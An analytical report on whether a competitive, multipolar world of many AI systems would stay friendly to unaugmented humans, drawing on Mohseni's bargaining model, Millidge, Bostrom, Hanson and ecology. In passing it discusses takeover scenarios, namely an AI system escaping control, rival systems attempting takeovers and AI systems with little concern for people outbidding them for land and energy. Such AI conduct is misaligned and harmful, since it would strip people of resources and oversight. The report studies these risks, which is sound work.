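# Whether a competitive world of many AI systems can stay friendly to unaugmented humans

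## The question, its terms and how to go about answering it

Some forecasts about advanced AI end with one system, or one group in charge of one system, deciding everything. Others end with many systems competing and trading with one another, some owned by firms and governments and some acting for themselves. The question here is whether this second kind of world would remain good for people who have not enhanced their own minds.

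Some decades into such a world, a city of a million people might have a hospital that buys diagnoses from one AI company and a tax office that runs on a rival's system. Each household would have an agent that haggles with the shops' agents over groceries and with the power company's agent over electricity. Other AI systems would own companies outright, bid for land on the edge of the city and lobby the council. The residents would include a retired teacher with a pension, a plumber, and a couple with two children at school, none of whom has a brain implant. They may use AI as a tool all day, but whether they eat well, keep their homes and can vote out the council would depend a good deal on what several thousand machine agents and their owners find worth doing.

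### Terms

A *pluralist world* (more often called *multipolar* in the literature) is one in which many AI systems and their owners hold power and none can dictate to all the others. A world can stay pluralist even if one system is much stronger than each of its rivals. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* of December 2025, pointed to the big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". Weaker parties can form coalitions against a system that is stronger than each of them but not stronger than all of them together.

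The alternative is a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy and controls the major features of its territory, including taxation. It need not be a dictator or a single machine. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and also a world whose advanced members have all come to share the same goals. So even a world with ten thousand AI systems would be a singleton if they always acted together. Similarly, Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic paper, that copies of one model, or several systems under one developer, may bargain as one party.

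An *unaugmented human* is a person whose mind has not been enhanced by an implant, genetic change or copying into a computer. The restriction matters because one common answer to the worry is that people should augment themselves. Millidge, for example, proposes brain interfaces that would let humans exchange thoughts with AI systems directly instead of through slow speech. That might work well for people who accept, but it leaves open how those who decline will fare.

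*Leverage* is what humans can withhold from AI systems or the losses they can impose on them. To quantify it, Mohseni's model defines *independence*, θ, as the fraction of its output that an AI population could produce with no human contribution. At θ = 0.9, the AI systems lose a tenth of their output if people stop cooperating. If people could also inflict losses worth another twentieth, say by cutting off power, AI systems with no concern for people would give up at most 15 per cent of all resources to reach a deal with them.

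*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system gives weight to what humans want, apart from what it gains by doing so. Mohseni writes it as a number α between 0 and 1, and sets the AI's payoff at

(1 − α) × (output towards its own goal) + α × (human payoff).

At α = 0 the system gives people resources only in return for what they supply, and at α = 1 its only goal is their welfare. Mohseni infers the system's preferences from its behaviour and makes no claim about its inner states. If AI systems stay tools with no goals of their own, α instead measures how much the owners who control them care about everyone else.

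### What "friendly" covers

A *friendly* world is one in which unaugmented humans survive, live at least as well as before advanced AI, and keep some say over their future. A world could meet some of these conditions and not others, so each needs to be judged separately.

Suppose the city's AI-run companies pay every resident a generous dividend, cure their illnesses and keep the streets safe. The council still meets, but its members cannot understand the systems that run the water, the courts and the budget, and when they vote against those systems' advice, nothing changes. This city passes on survival and living standard but fails on say. Suppose instead that the council keeps real powers, but AI companies outbid residents for land and electricity until rent and heating take up most of a pension. The residents have then lost their living standard but kept their say, at least for now.

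How much it matters if humans lose their say depends partly on values. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, allows that some versions of this loss could look like a utopia, with people happy in a society that benevolent AI systems run expertly. Mohseni distinguishes people who want only consumption from people who also value the power to correct the AI. An AI with a modest goal has little reason to harm the first group, because satisfying them takes few resources. The second group is harder to satisfy, because every correction makes the AI achieve less of its own goal. It will accept correction only if it cares about these people to some degree, and the more often they would use the power, the more it has to care.

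This report judges living standards against the *pre-AI baseline*, meaning how well off humans were before advanced AI. This test is demanding in one respect, because a peaceful bargain that both parties prefer to a breakdown can still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met. The weaker party may accept such a bargain because a breakdown could take away things it used to have. The test is lenient in another respect, because in an economy a thousand times larger, people could pass it with a tiny share of the total. Mohseni does not claim that the baseline is the right standard, and says that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently. The test should be applied to ordinary people rather than to the average, because a small group that controls the chips on which AI depends could raise the mean above the baseline while most people are below it.

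### The case that good treatment will not last

*Human relevance* is the condition in which other agents do better when humans take part, so that they have a reason to treat humans well. The pessimistic argument holds that advanced AI wears this condition away:

1. AI systems become able to act on their own, carrying long tasks through without a person directing each step.
2. They become general enough to replace people in every role, including management, policing and government.
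3. Competition rewards whoever replaces people.
4. Institutions treat people well largely because they need them.
5. So, as replacement proceeds, good treatment loses its support.

Humans could lose their influence without a sudden takeover or any AI system scheming. A paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues discusses this *gradual disempowerment*, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture. Drawing on that paper, 80,000 Hours describes how this might happen through steps that are each sensible for whoever takes them. A financial firm adopts AI traders and prospers, so its competitors follow. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI advisers and the share price plummets, because the advisers had the better strategy.

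The argument can be challenged on the word "every" in premise 2 and the word "largely" in premise 4. On the first, Mohseni grants that AI's dependence on people need not end if new tasks for humans keep appearing. On the second, 80,000 Hours list votes and consumer demand, alongside the reliance on human labour and thinking, among the things that keep institutions roughly in line with human interests. The argument is weaker to the extent that votes could keep them in line alone.

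The last is the conclusion, which is only that good treatment loses one of its supports. Bad treatment follows only with a further premise, that AI systems or their owners want something people have. The relevant things are *rival resources*, which are land, energy, raw material and anything else that leaves less for others when one party uses it. Mohseni agrees that an AI able to get what it wants without touching human possessions would leave people at their baseline. He adds that an AI could harm people without a war, by outbidding them for land and energy.

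Mohseni's own version of the argument is tighter. He proves within his model that people stay above the pre-AI baseline only if they have enough leverage or the AI has enough alignment. He assumes that this leverage runs out as AI grows more capable, and he openly states and defends that assumption. The last step concerns *selection*, the process by which AI variants that gain more resources or copies become more common. If selection operates, alignment lasts only while something reliably penalises the variants that keep everything for themselves.

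### The case that people keep a place

The hopeful argument also starts from competition, and draws the opposite conclusion:

1. The world is too varied for one strategy to win everywhere.
2. Variety keeps many kinds of agent in business, each in the settings that suit it.
3. Cooperation pays, so agents that trade, keep their word and punish cheats do better than agents that fight.
4. So people keep a place, as one kind of agent among many.

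Much of the support comes from ecology, where fierce competition among plankton has produced many species and no single winner. A forum post, *Have you read Drexler's CAIS proposal?*, asks whether humans could coexist with many AI agents in the same way. Pessimists also have to answer Millidge's argument that things people value, such as kindness, loyalty and liberal institutions, arose under competition because groups that had them beat groups that did not.

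The writer Ramez Naam makes a political case for a "Plural" future over a "Singleton" one. He argues that plural societies have done the most for their members' well-being and freedom, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different. A reader replied beneath his post that diversity is not automatically good, citing a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That is a fair objection about whether a plural world would be safe, but Naam's historical point still stands because it is mainly about tyranny.

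The hopeful argument is weak at its last step. Variety and cooperation among agents do not by themselves give any particular agent a place. A comment under Millidge's transcript describes how machines could form a society with its own trust, coalitions and even play, in which people have no part. To reach its conclusion, the hopeful side must also assume either that people will keep offering something others cannot get more cheaply elsewhere, or that the society's rules will protect people whether or not they do.

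Serious people hold each of these views. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that well-paid work may remain for most humans because AI is in limited supply, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thinks humans have a lasting advantage because people care about other people. He cites the economist Robin Hanson on protection by rules. Hanson would rely on a law that all parties accept, with humans living on income from what they own. Optimists and pessimists thus disagree mostly about whether humans will stay relevant and what could substitute for that relevance. Both sides can agree that there will be many AI systems.

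### Where the question came from

Hanson did much of the early economics. In the growth model of his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines first raise wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable, then lower wages by taking over those jobs. In 2008 he described the resulting society in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Billions of machine minds, copied from scanned human brains, live in the space of a skyscraper and pay rents that most humans can't afford. Wages may fall too low for most humans to live on, but Hanson thought even a small part of the new wealth would let people live comfortably somewhere. He later wrote a book about such a world, *The Age of Em*, and discussed it at a seminar covered in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. Because his machine minds are copies of people, he expects them to gossip, fall in love and make art. AI systems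 built some other way might not, so his economics applies to them better than his sociology does.

Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not, but he gave a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, sets out its main economic argument. If substitutes for human workers are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong, then wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live. All income goes to the owners of capital, and people who own none depend on charity or redistribution. The conditions matter as much as the prediction because a government can change at least two of them.

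*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gave the pessimists their general mechanism. In a competition, whoever sacrifices some other value for an advantage gets ahead, until that value is gone. Millidge's keynote was partly a reply to that essay. He divided AI futures into "AI monotheism", in which one self-improving system takes all the power and its alignment is nearly the only thing that matters, and "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of systems compete in some sort of equilibrium. He admitted that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on" in the polytheistic case.

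### The tests and their order

The disagreement breaks up into seven smaller questions, which can have different answers:

1. Will there go on being many AI systems? If one of them wins outright, everything turns on how well aligned it is, and most of the list falls away.
2. Will AI systems go on needing people?
3. Will human work pay enough to live on?
4. Will people who own things keep them?
5. Will governments and culture serve people they do not need?
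6. Will competition remove AI systems that spend resources on people?
7. Will cooperation among AI systems include people?

The question of how much AI systems need people comes before the question of wages, because need limits what people can ask for, though it does not determine what they get. Mohseni shows that if AI systems can buy the same input from any of several identical groups of people, those groups undercut each other and gain nothing from being needed. AI systems might therefore depend heavily on human work and still pay badly for it.

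People can be supported by wages, property or politics, and each matters more if the one before it fails. While work pays, the plumber needs neither shares nor welfare. Once it stops paying, income has to come from ownership. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What the Future Holds*, reads Hanson as expecting this, with humans living well on land, capital and robots while the robots scrape by on their wages. But people who own nothing would have no such income, and owners would rely on courts and legislatures to uphold their titles. If wages fail, politics therefore has to protect those who have property and provide for those who do not.

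If politics fails as well, what people get depends on what AI systems and their owners choose to give them. The selection test is whether the generous ones can stay in business. The cooperation test is whether rules that AI systems keep among themselves, such as rules against theft, would also protect a retired teacher with a house and nothing to trade. These pressures can begin before wages or politics fail, since selection among AI systems can start as soon as there are variants to choose between.

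The tests also concern different parts of friendliness. If wages collapse, that threatens the living standard of people without property, and if politics fails, they lose their say. People's survival is in doubt if they have lost income and protection, no AI system with resources to spare cares about them, and somebody else wants the land or energy they use.

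## Will there go on being many AI systems?

Passing this test requires many independent centres of control, because many AI systems that always act together amount to a singleton. Most arguments for lasting variety, especially those from biology, are about how many kinds of system there will be, and they need a further step to reach a conclusion about who controls them.

### Why one system might not win everywhere

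Intelligence may bring diminishing returns, so that each improvement achieves less than the one before. A weather forecaster with ten times the computing power cannot see ten times further ahead, because small errors in the measurements grow too quickly. Millidge thinks most real-world returns diminish like this. He says a runaway by one self-improving system would need returns at least proportional to its intelligence.

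A simple mathematical model shows why the shape of the returns matters. Let x be the capability of an AI system that improves itself at a rate proportional to xᵃ. Two developers start with systems of capability 4 and 1, and neither learns from the other.

| Returns | Exponent a | Leader and follower at the start | Leader and follower later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diminishing | ½ | 4 and 1 | 100 and 81 |
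| Proportional | 1 | 4 and 1 | 400 and 100 |
| Increasing | 2 | 4 and 1 | 20 and 1.25 |

With diminishing returns, the leader's advantage shrinks from 4 times the follower's level to 1.23 times. With proportional returns, it stays at 4 times. With increasing returns, it grows to 16 times over the same period, and soon afterwards, under the formula, the leader reaches infinity while the follower has hardly moved. No real system would reach infinity, but the leader could get far enough ahead to end the competition before the formula stopped applying.

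The model treats each developer as having a single AI system, but an owner who can't make a system much smarter can still buy more chips and run more copies of it. A commenter on Millidge's talk compared this to a zombie horde, because an AI that gets more chips makes more copies of itself, which go after more resources. So even if there are diminishing returns to making a single system more intelligent, the returns to its owner's wealth may not diminish.

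Limited resources favour specialisation. In Millidge's biological version of this argument, an organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the others. An AI system likewise has limited chips and time to answer. Suppose each system has ten points to divide between speed and depth. A generalist with five points in each loses instant fraud checks to a system with nine in speed, and loses drug design to a system with nine in depth. It keeps only the customers who want some of both. This is a good argument against one system doing everything, though a rich enough owner could build both specialists.

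The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason that applies to owners as well. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that an economy runs largely on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is leaving half-empty. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it goes out of date before a central planner can collect it. Prices let people act on it anyway. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users everywhere economise on it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

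AI weakens part of this argument. A central system with sensors everywhere could gather much of the information Hayek thought no planner could, and process it in time. But people also have reasons to withhold information. A household's agent will not tell the power company's agent the highest price the family would pay. To learn that price, a central planner would have to control the household's agent or force it to answer, so Hayek's argument is weakest once somebody can compel disclosure.

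Distance does little to preserve many separate AI systems on Earth, because light can reach the far side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second. Distance would matter for much larger minds. Millidge estimates that a mind spread around a star would take a few minutes over each thought. To settle Alpha Centauri, it would have to send a successor and trust that the successor's goals would not drift.

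New systems also create openings for others, a process biologists call niche construction. Once households have agents that negotiate over electricity, somebody can sell a system that checks whether those agents secretly favor the power company, and somebody else can build one that tricks the agents.

### How a mixture can be stable

Under *frequency-dependent selection*, a strategy's success depends on how common it is. If that success provokes countermeasures, the strategy loses its advantage as it spreads.

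Suppose the households of a city choose between two kinds of electricity agent. Steady agents buy power round the clock and save a household 7 dollars a month, whatever the neighbours do. Night agents buy only after midnight, when power is cheap, but the more of them there are, the more they push up the night price. If p is the share of households that use night agents, each of these saves 12 − 10p dollars. Every month, households drift towards whatever is saving more:

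new share of night agents = p × (12 − 10p) ÷ (average saving of all households)

| Month | Night agents, starting from 10% | Night agents, starting from 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 79% |
| 2 | 21% | 69% |
| 5 | 38% | 55% |
| 10 | 48% | 50% |

Both columns approach 50 per cent, where the two kinds save the same amount. Above that point, night agents save less than steady ones and lose customers; below it, the reverse happens. Neither kind can eliminate the other, because each has the advantage when it is in the minority.

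The result depends on the minus sign. If night agents instead pool their orders for a bulk discount, and each saves 4 + 6p dollars, the two kinds still save the same at 50 per cent, but the balance is unstable. At 60 per cent, night agents save 7.60 dollars each and spread until every household has one. At 40 per cent, they save 6.40 dollars each and die out. Competition among AI systems will therefore preserve variety where success mostly provokes countermeasures, but destroy it where success mostly leads to more success.

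Millidge likens frequency-dependent selection to coalition politics, in which the others band together against whoever is taking over. One important difference is that a coalition has to notice the danger, agree on who bears the burden and act before it is too late. The households in the example need no plan, since each just looks at its bill.

### The plankton puzzle

Millidge's main evidence for variety under harsh competition comes from plankton. The ocean contains many plankton species, but ecologists long had reason to expect few, because their rule of *competitive exclusion* holds that two species limited by the same single resource cannot both persist in constant conditions.

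Suppose species A can replace its dead as long as the water holds at least 2 units of phosphate, while species B needs 3. When phosphate is plentiful, both multiply. As they use it up, the level falls to 3, and B's population stops growing. A's population is still growing, so the level keeps falling towards 2, and B now dies faster than it reproduces. The species that can live on the least phosphate displaces the other, even if its advantage is small. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, together on the same food, and one drove out the other.

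The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961) why this does not happen in lakes and seas. Dozens of species of phytoplankton, drifting organisms that live by photosynthesis, share a small volume of well-mixed water. They all need light and much the same few nutrients, and competition should be fiercest in summer, when those nutrients run short. Under the rule, only one species or a handful should survive.

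Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change too quickly for one species to eliminate the others. If the better competitor needs months to eliminate its rival but the temperature and light change within weeks, the advantage passes to another species first. He also thought that predators and mutual dependence might play some part.

Biologists have since found several more explanations. One is that different species run short of different resources. In the 1970s David Tilman grew two diatoms, which are algae with glassy shells, on phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* coped better with scarce phosphate, and *Cyclotella* with scarce silicate. They coexisted when phosphate limited *Cyclotella* and silicate limited *Asterionella*. Even light can be more than one resource. Maayke Stomp and colleagues showed in 2004 that red and green picocyanobacteria, which are tiny photosynthetic bacteria,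 can live together because they absorb different colours.

Differences of this kind allow roughly one species for each limiting resource, which is still too few. In 1999, Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed with a mathematical model that competition for three or more resources can itself produce endless oscillations or chaos, which can let many species persist on a few resources even if the weather never changes. Elisa Benincà and colleagues later kept a plankton community from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory under steady conditions for more than six years, and the populations of its species fluctuated chaotically throughout.

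Viruses are a further explanation. A virus that infects one species spreads fastest when that species is abundant, so a species' success leads to an epidemic. Microbiologists call this pattern "kill the winner", and it is a pure form of frequency dependence.

This research supports Millidge's conclusion but undermines his argument for it. He described the ocean as mostly uniform, with really no niches, yet full of variety. The ocean turned out to have many differences that nobody had noticed. The exclusion rule does hold in a flask that is uniform and has one limiting nutrient.

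Some of these mechanisms have clear counterparts among AI systems. Different developers can run short of different resources, such as chips, electricity, data or customers' trust. Technology may change fast enough to displace each leader in turn. Attackers will put the most effort into breaking the most widely used model, much as viruses do best on the most common host. But AI systems and their owners could buy a rival, deliberately copy its best trait or agree to merge with it. Plankton species can't do any of these things, so they provide no evidence about what would happen if AI systems did.

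### Teams of different agents

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that deep discoveries will come from diverse groups of AI agents, not from one superintelligent agent. They rely partly on a proof by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual problem solvers.

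In this result, agents take turns improving a solution, each working until its own method gets stuck. Suppose one agent gets stuck at solutions X, Y and the best one, while another gets stuck at Z and the best one. Either agent may stop at a poor solution when working alone, but together they stop only at the best one, because it is the only solution where both are stuck. The agents that score highest on their own may all have similar methods, in which case a team of them gets stuck in the same places.

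Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that varied groups keep unpopular ideas alive. For decades most researchers thought stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept looking for bacteria and turned out to be right. A more uniform community might have dropped the idea for good. Communities also benefit from having both cautious and boldly speculative researchers, since one person can't easily be both. Singer and Garzino Demo hold that none of this depends on anything specifically human, and that working in groups has fewer drawbacks for AI agents than for people.

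The case is sound within limits. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that Hong and Page's theorem follows largely from its assumptions, and a single system that could switch between many methods would get much of the benefit by itself. The case is also less relevant here because one company could own and run the whole team. A leading company that took the advice would keep many different agents inside the firm and might pull further ahead of everyone outside it.

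The same gap affects an older idea, *comprehensive AI services*. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also describes projects the Foresight Institute wants to fund, presents it as one route to a pluralist future. AI would consist of many services, each doing a given task with limited time and resources, and other services would automate the research that creates new ones. A single superintelligent agent need not appear. But whoever owned the services that build other services would have unusual power, so the design would have to spread that ownership too.

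### What could produce a single winner

Frontier AI already has some increasing returns. Training a model costs a great deal once, while serving another customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers can spend the most on the next model. Singer and Garzino Demo note that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, gave the industry a recipe for improving models by increasing scale. The same laws show diminishing returns. In the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that made them famous, ten times the computing power cut a model's prediction error by only about a tenth. A competitor with a tenth of the money can thus stay fairly close on that measure, though in some markets a small difference in error might still decide who wins the customers.

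AI that improves AI could strengthen the feedback. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead turns into a larger ratio. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies the leader's computing power by a hundred and lets it find the remaining improvements before anyone else.

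A lead that stays constant in calendar time can become dangerous if progress speeds up. If one developer is always six months ahead and capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If AI researchers speed up progress until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Followers can try to catch up by copying published ideas, hiring the leader's staff or training on its model's answers, but these methods take time and work poorly against a discovery that the leader keeps secret.

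Millidge makes the case for many systems, but he has a worry about coordination costs that may be harder to answer. He asks why the ancient Egyptians do not rule the world. Each conquest should make the next one easier, since new land pays for more troops, who can take more land. But a pharaoh has to rely on generals, who may seize the throne, and tax collectors, who may keep the taxes. An empire stops growing when controlling another province costs more than the province yields.

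Suppose each province yields 1 unit of revenue and the nth province costs n/50 units to control. A ruler gains from expanding up to 50 provinces and loses on the fifty-first, so a world of 150 provinces has room for at least three empires. If the cost falls to n/200, even the last province costs only 0.75 units, and control costs would not stop one ruler from taking all 150.

AI might cause such a fall. Millidge suggests that an AI system could send a copy of itself in place of a general and stay in constant contact with it. Systems that began as rivals might also merge. He thinks minds could then grow as organisms did when single cells joined into animals. He calls a singleton a "fixed point" because the world would not leave that state once it got there.

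If a singleton can never end, the world will eventually end up with one, provided that the yearly chance of one arising never drops towards zero. But this could take a very long time. At a chance of 1 per cent a year, a pluralist world has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and at 0.1 per cent a year it has a 90 per cent chance. For anyone now alive, or their grandchildren, the yearly rate matters much more than whether a singleton eventually arises.

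A ruler that relies on copies may still have to spend resources monitoring them. Copies that do different work in different places learn different things, and some may start to pursue their own growth at the expense of the whole, which Millidge calls "mind cancer". He also suggests that AI systems might behave like slime moulds, whose cells join up to reproduce and then separate. Pluralism could survive any number of such mergers, so long as the parties could still leave.

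A merger also differs from a conquest in that systems able to refuse will join only on terms they like, and Millidge expects the merged mind's values to reflect those of its members. Those values might be less arbitrary than the values of a singleton that grew from a single developer's mistake. The merged mind would still fail this test, and whether it gave any weight to people's interests would depend on whether cooperation among AI systems included people.

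### Whether people would prefer one system

Pluralism might also end because governments decide it is too dangerous. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the fears that could persuade them. AI could help many groups make biological weapons or mount devastating cyberattacks, rival systems might keep attempting takeovers, and parties who would all gain from restraint might fail to agree on it. A single authority with close surveillance could in theory prevent all of this. According to the essay, if AI arrives soon, most scenarios end in centralisation, either because governments take over the laboratories or because one system escapes control.

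It also lists dangers of a singleton. Concentrated power attracts ruthless people, and one organisation tests its own system for deception less thoroughly than many rivals would. The most immediate danger is that an attempt to build a singleton could start a war. Several countries can already destroy civilisation, and one of them might strike first if it expected a rival to achieve permanent supremacy.

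Besides making a historical case against concentrated power, Naam objects that a singleton would be safe only if its one design were right and its builders were both the most trustworthy people and the first to succeed. He argues that in a world with many AI systems, safety comes from billions of people having capable AI and checking one another. He expects accidents and misuse, as with the printing press and the internet, but thinks the benefits will again outweigh them. He adds that fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

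History is a reason to distrust any single authority, but it is weaker evidence that pluralism will be stable. No past government could copy its most loyal official a million times, so the limits on empire that Millidge describes always applied. Those limits may have kept power spread out, and AI could remove them. It can be true both that a singleton would be dangerous and that people might get one without choosing it.

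Buterin (2023) agrees that people have choices to make. In *My techno-optimism*, he wrote that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit will not by itself lead technology in the right directions. If this is right, we should not expect ordinary competition to produce the technologies that keep power dispersed. He therefore favours a deliberate programme of defensive technology.

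He later debated acceleration with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, known online as Beff Jezos. The podcast a16z crypto aired the debate in March 2026 as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, and its parent, the venture-capital firm a16z, re-released it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*. The notes to the March episode contrast effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which favours pushing progress as fast as possible, with d/acc, where the d stands for defensive or decentralised, which would accelerate more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. About eighteen minutes of the debate covered open source, open hardware and local intelligence. These matter for pluralism because a company cannot switch off a model that runs on somebody else's machine.

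### Who leads now

By early 2026, several developers were at the frontier of AI. Singer and Garzino Demo name prominent recent models from seven developers, five of them American and two Chinese. The leader had also changed often. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for most of a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place at some point between then and the end of 2025. But votes on chat answers are a rough guide to power, and public rankings omit models that developers keep for their own use.

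Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, limit what a leading company can withhold. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a combined index of many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. Epoch AI used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may have shrunk less than they suggest. Even with the longest lag, people shut out by every leading company would have had a model no more than two years out of date, if they could get the chips to run it.

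Concentration is greatest in chips. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset and China 15 per cent. The share held by companies, rather than governments or universities, had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The two firms are in different countries and neither could run the world's AI alone, but a government that controlled either one could cut off its rivals' supply.

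The world is pluralist for now, with several AI developers, short leads and available open models. These facts are weaker evidence about the future, because the danger depends on how long a lead lasts compared with how long it takes to turn into dominance. A three-month lead is harmless if seizing a decisive advantage would take ten years. If AI-driven research cut that to two months, the frequent changes of leader up to 2025 would not be evidence that pluralism will last. Pluralism is therefore a reasonable expectation for the near term, but a much less secure one if AI research comes to run mostly without people and control by copying takes few resources.

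### Signs that pluralism is failing

The earliest sign would probably be a lengthening lead. Readers can check how many months a second developer takes to match each new best model, and how many an open model takes. One long gap could be chance, but several in a row, each longer than the last, would suggest that the leader's advantage had become self-reinforcing. A constant gap would also be worrying if the whole field were speeding up, because a six-month lead can grow from a twofold advantage to a 64-fold one.

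This measure fails if the leader stops releasing its best systems. A developer that expected its AI to improve itself could earn more by keeping the system for its own research than by selling access. Signs that a developer is doing this include computing power that grows much faster than its sales would require, and a widening gap between the systems outside evaluators have tested and those the developer uses internally.

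A large market share is less alarming if customers can leave. A better test of the leader's power is whether a rival or a country could manage after the leader cut it off. It would keep some independence if it could switch to another supplier within weeks or run an open model on its own chips. An owner with more computing power than all the others combined would be close to the point where no coalition could stop it, especially if it could also block their supply of chips.

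AI systems can remain numerous while losing their independence from one another. A city might have forty competing agents that all run on one company's base model and receive its updates every night. One test of their independence is whether they make the same mistakes on the same day. Another is whether any of them ever takes a negotiating position that costs that company money.

Mergers deserve the same attention as takeovers. When AI developers or their systems agree to pool control, the most important terms are those on leaving, which determine who keeps a separate copy, who holds the chips, and whether a member that withdrew could still defend itself. If the leading laboratories gave up their own data centres to join a combined government project, they might be unable to leave in practice even if the agreement allowed it.

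## Will AI systems go on needing people?

A party that others need can refuse to help, and the others will usually concede something to prevent that. If the city's AI companies cannot run their data centres without local electricians, the electricians can strike. The retired teacher has no such power. She may still gain if the electricians bargain for the whole city, but once machines can do the wiring, a strike does the companies no harm and she loses that protection too.

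Mohseni uses his November 2026 model to work out how much people can gain from this power to refuse and when it stops being enough.

### The two sides of the bargain

The human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials there are. People get a share x and the AI systems get the rest. In his calculations Mohseni sets the human payoff at

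1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources raises the payoff by less than the one before, and the payoff never exceeds 1.

Before AI, people had all resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI then raises s, the productivity of resources in human hands. If s rises to 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to get back to 0.63, because 10 × 0.1 is again 1. If s rises to 100, they need only a hundredth.

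The AI systems turn resources into output towards their own goal. Their capability, κ, is the output they get from each unit of resources if people receive enough to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise they get only θκ from each unit, where θ is their independence.

This bargain doesn't require actual negotiation. It fails if the two sides stop cooperating, in which case the AI systems keep all the resources and produce a fraction θ of their full output. A bargain guarantees people only what they would have left after such a breakdown, which may be less than the pre-AI baseline.

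### The most that AI systems would give

AI systems with an independence (θ) of 0.8 produce 80 per cent of their full output alone. With human help, they produce at the full rate on whatever resources they keep, so they gain from cooperating only if they keep more than 80 per cent. Systems that don't care about people will therefore give them at most 20 per cent of the resources. In general, the limit is 1 − θ, the fraction of full output that human cooperation adds.

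That is close to common sense, since no buyer pays more than a purchase is worth. The result becomes informative when compared with what people need.

| Independence | Most that AI systems would give | Human payoff at that share, if resources are 10 times as productive | Human payoff at that share, if 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
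| 0.95 | 5% | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If productivity rises tenfold, exchange can keep people above the baseline of 0.63 only while the AI systems' independence is below 0.9. If it rises a hundredfold, the limit is 0.99. At full independence no rise in productivity helps, because people receive no resources to work with. The limit can be lower than the table shows. If maintaining any human workforce took 15 per cent of resources, the AI systems would stop supporting it once their independence passed 0.85.

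This condition does not include capability. If κ rises a thousandfold, human help adds a thousand times as much output, but the AI systems also give up a thousand times as much output for each unit of resources they give to people. More capable AI threatens this kind of bargain only if it also depends less on people. Mohseni assumes it will, because AI may learn to do all the work that people do and robots may take over the supply chain for computing.

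The limit is the most that people could get, and they may get far less. Suppose independence is 0.2, so that people account for 80 per cent of AI output, but the AI systems have nearly all the bargaining power. Suppose also that productivity has risen tenfold, the workforce needs 5 per cent of resources to keep going, and people would lose half of their old payoff in a breakdown. The AI systems then give people 5 per cent, which yields a payoff of 0.39. People accept because a breakdown would leave them with 0.32.

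AI's growing bargaining power can push people below the baseline even while exchange could still support them. Mohseni follows one path on which AI gains capability, independence and bargaining power together, and resources are three times as productive in human hands. People then need a third of resources to match the baseline, so exchange could in principle support them until AI's independence reaches 0.67, but they fall below the baseline at about 0.34. He chose the numbers for illustration, and a different path would give a different threshold.

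A pluralist world helps people here if several AI systems bid for human cooperation, because the bidding pushes the human share up towards the limit. At an independence of 0.8, competition could raise the share from 5 per cent to 20, but at 0.95 no amount of competition could raise it above 5 per cent. Comparative advantage, which is why even someone who is worse at every task can benefit from trade, does not raise the limit either.

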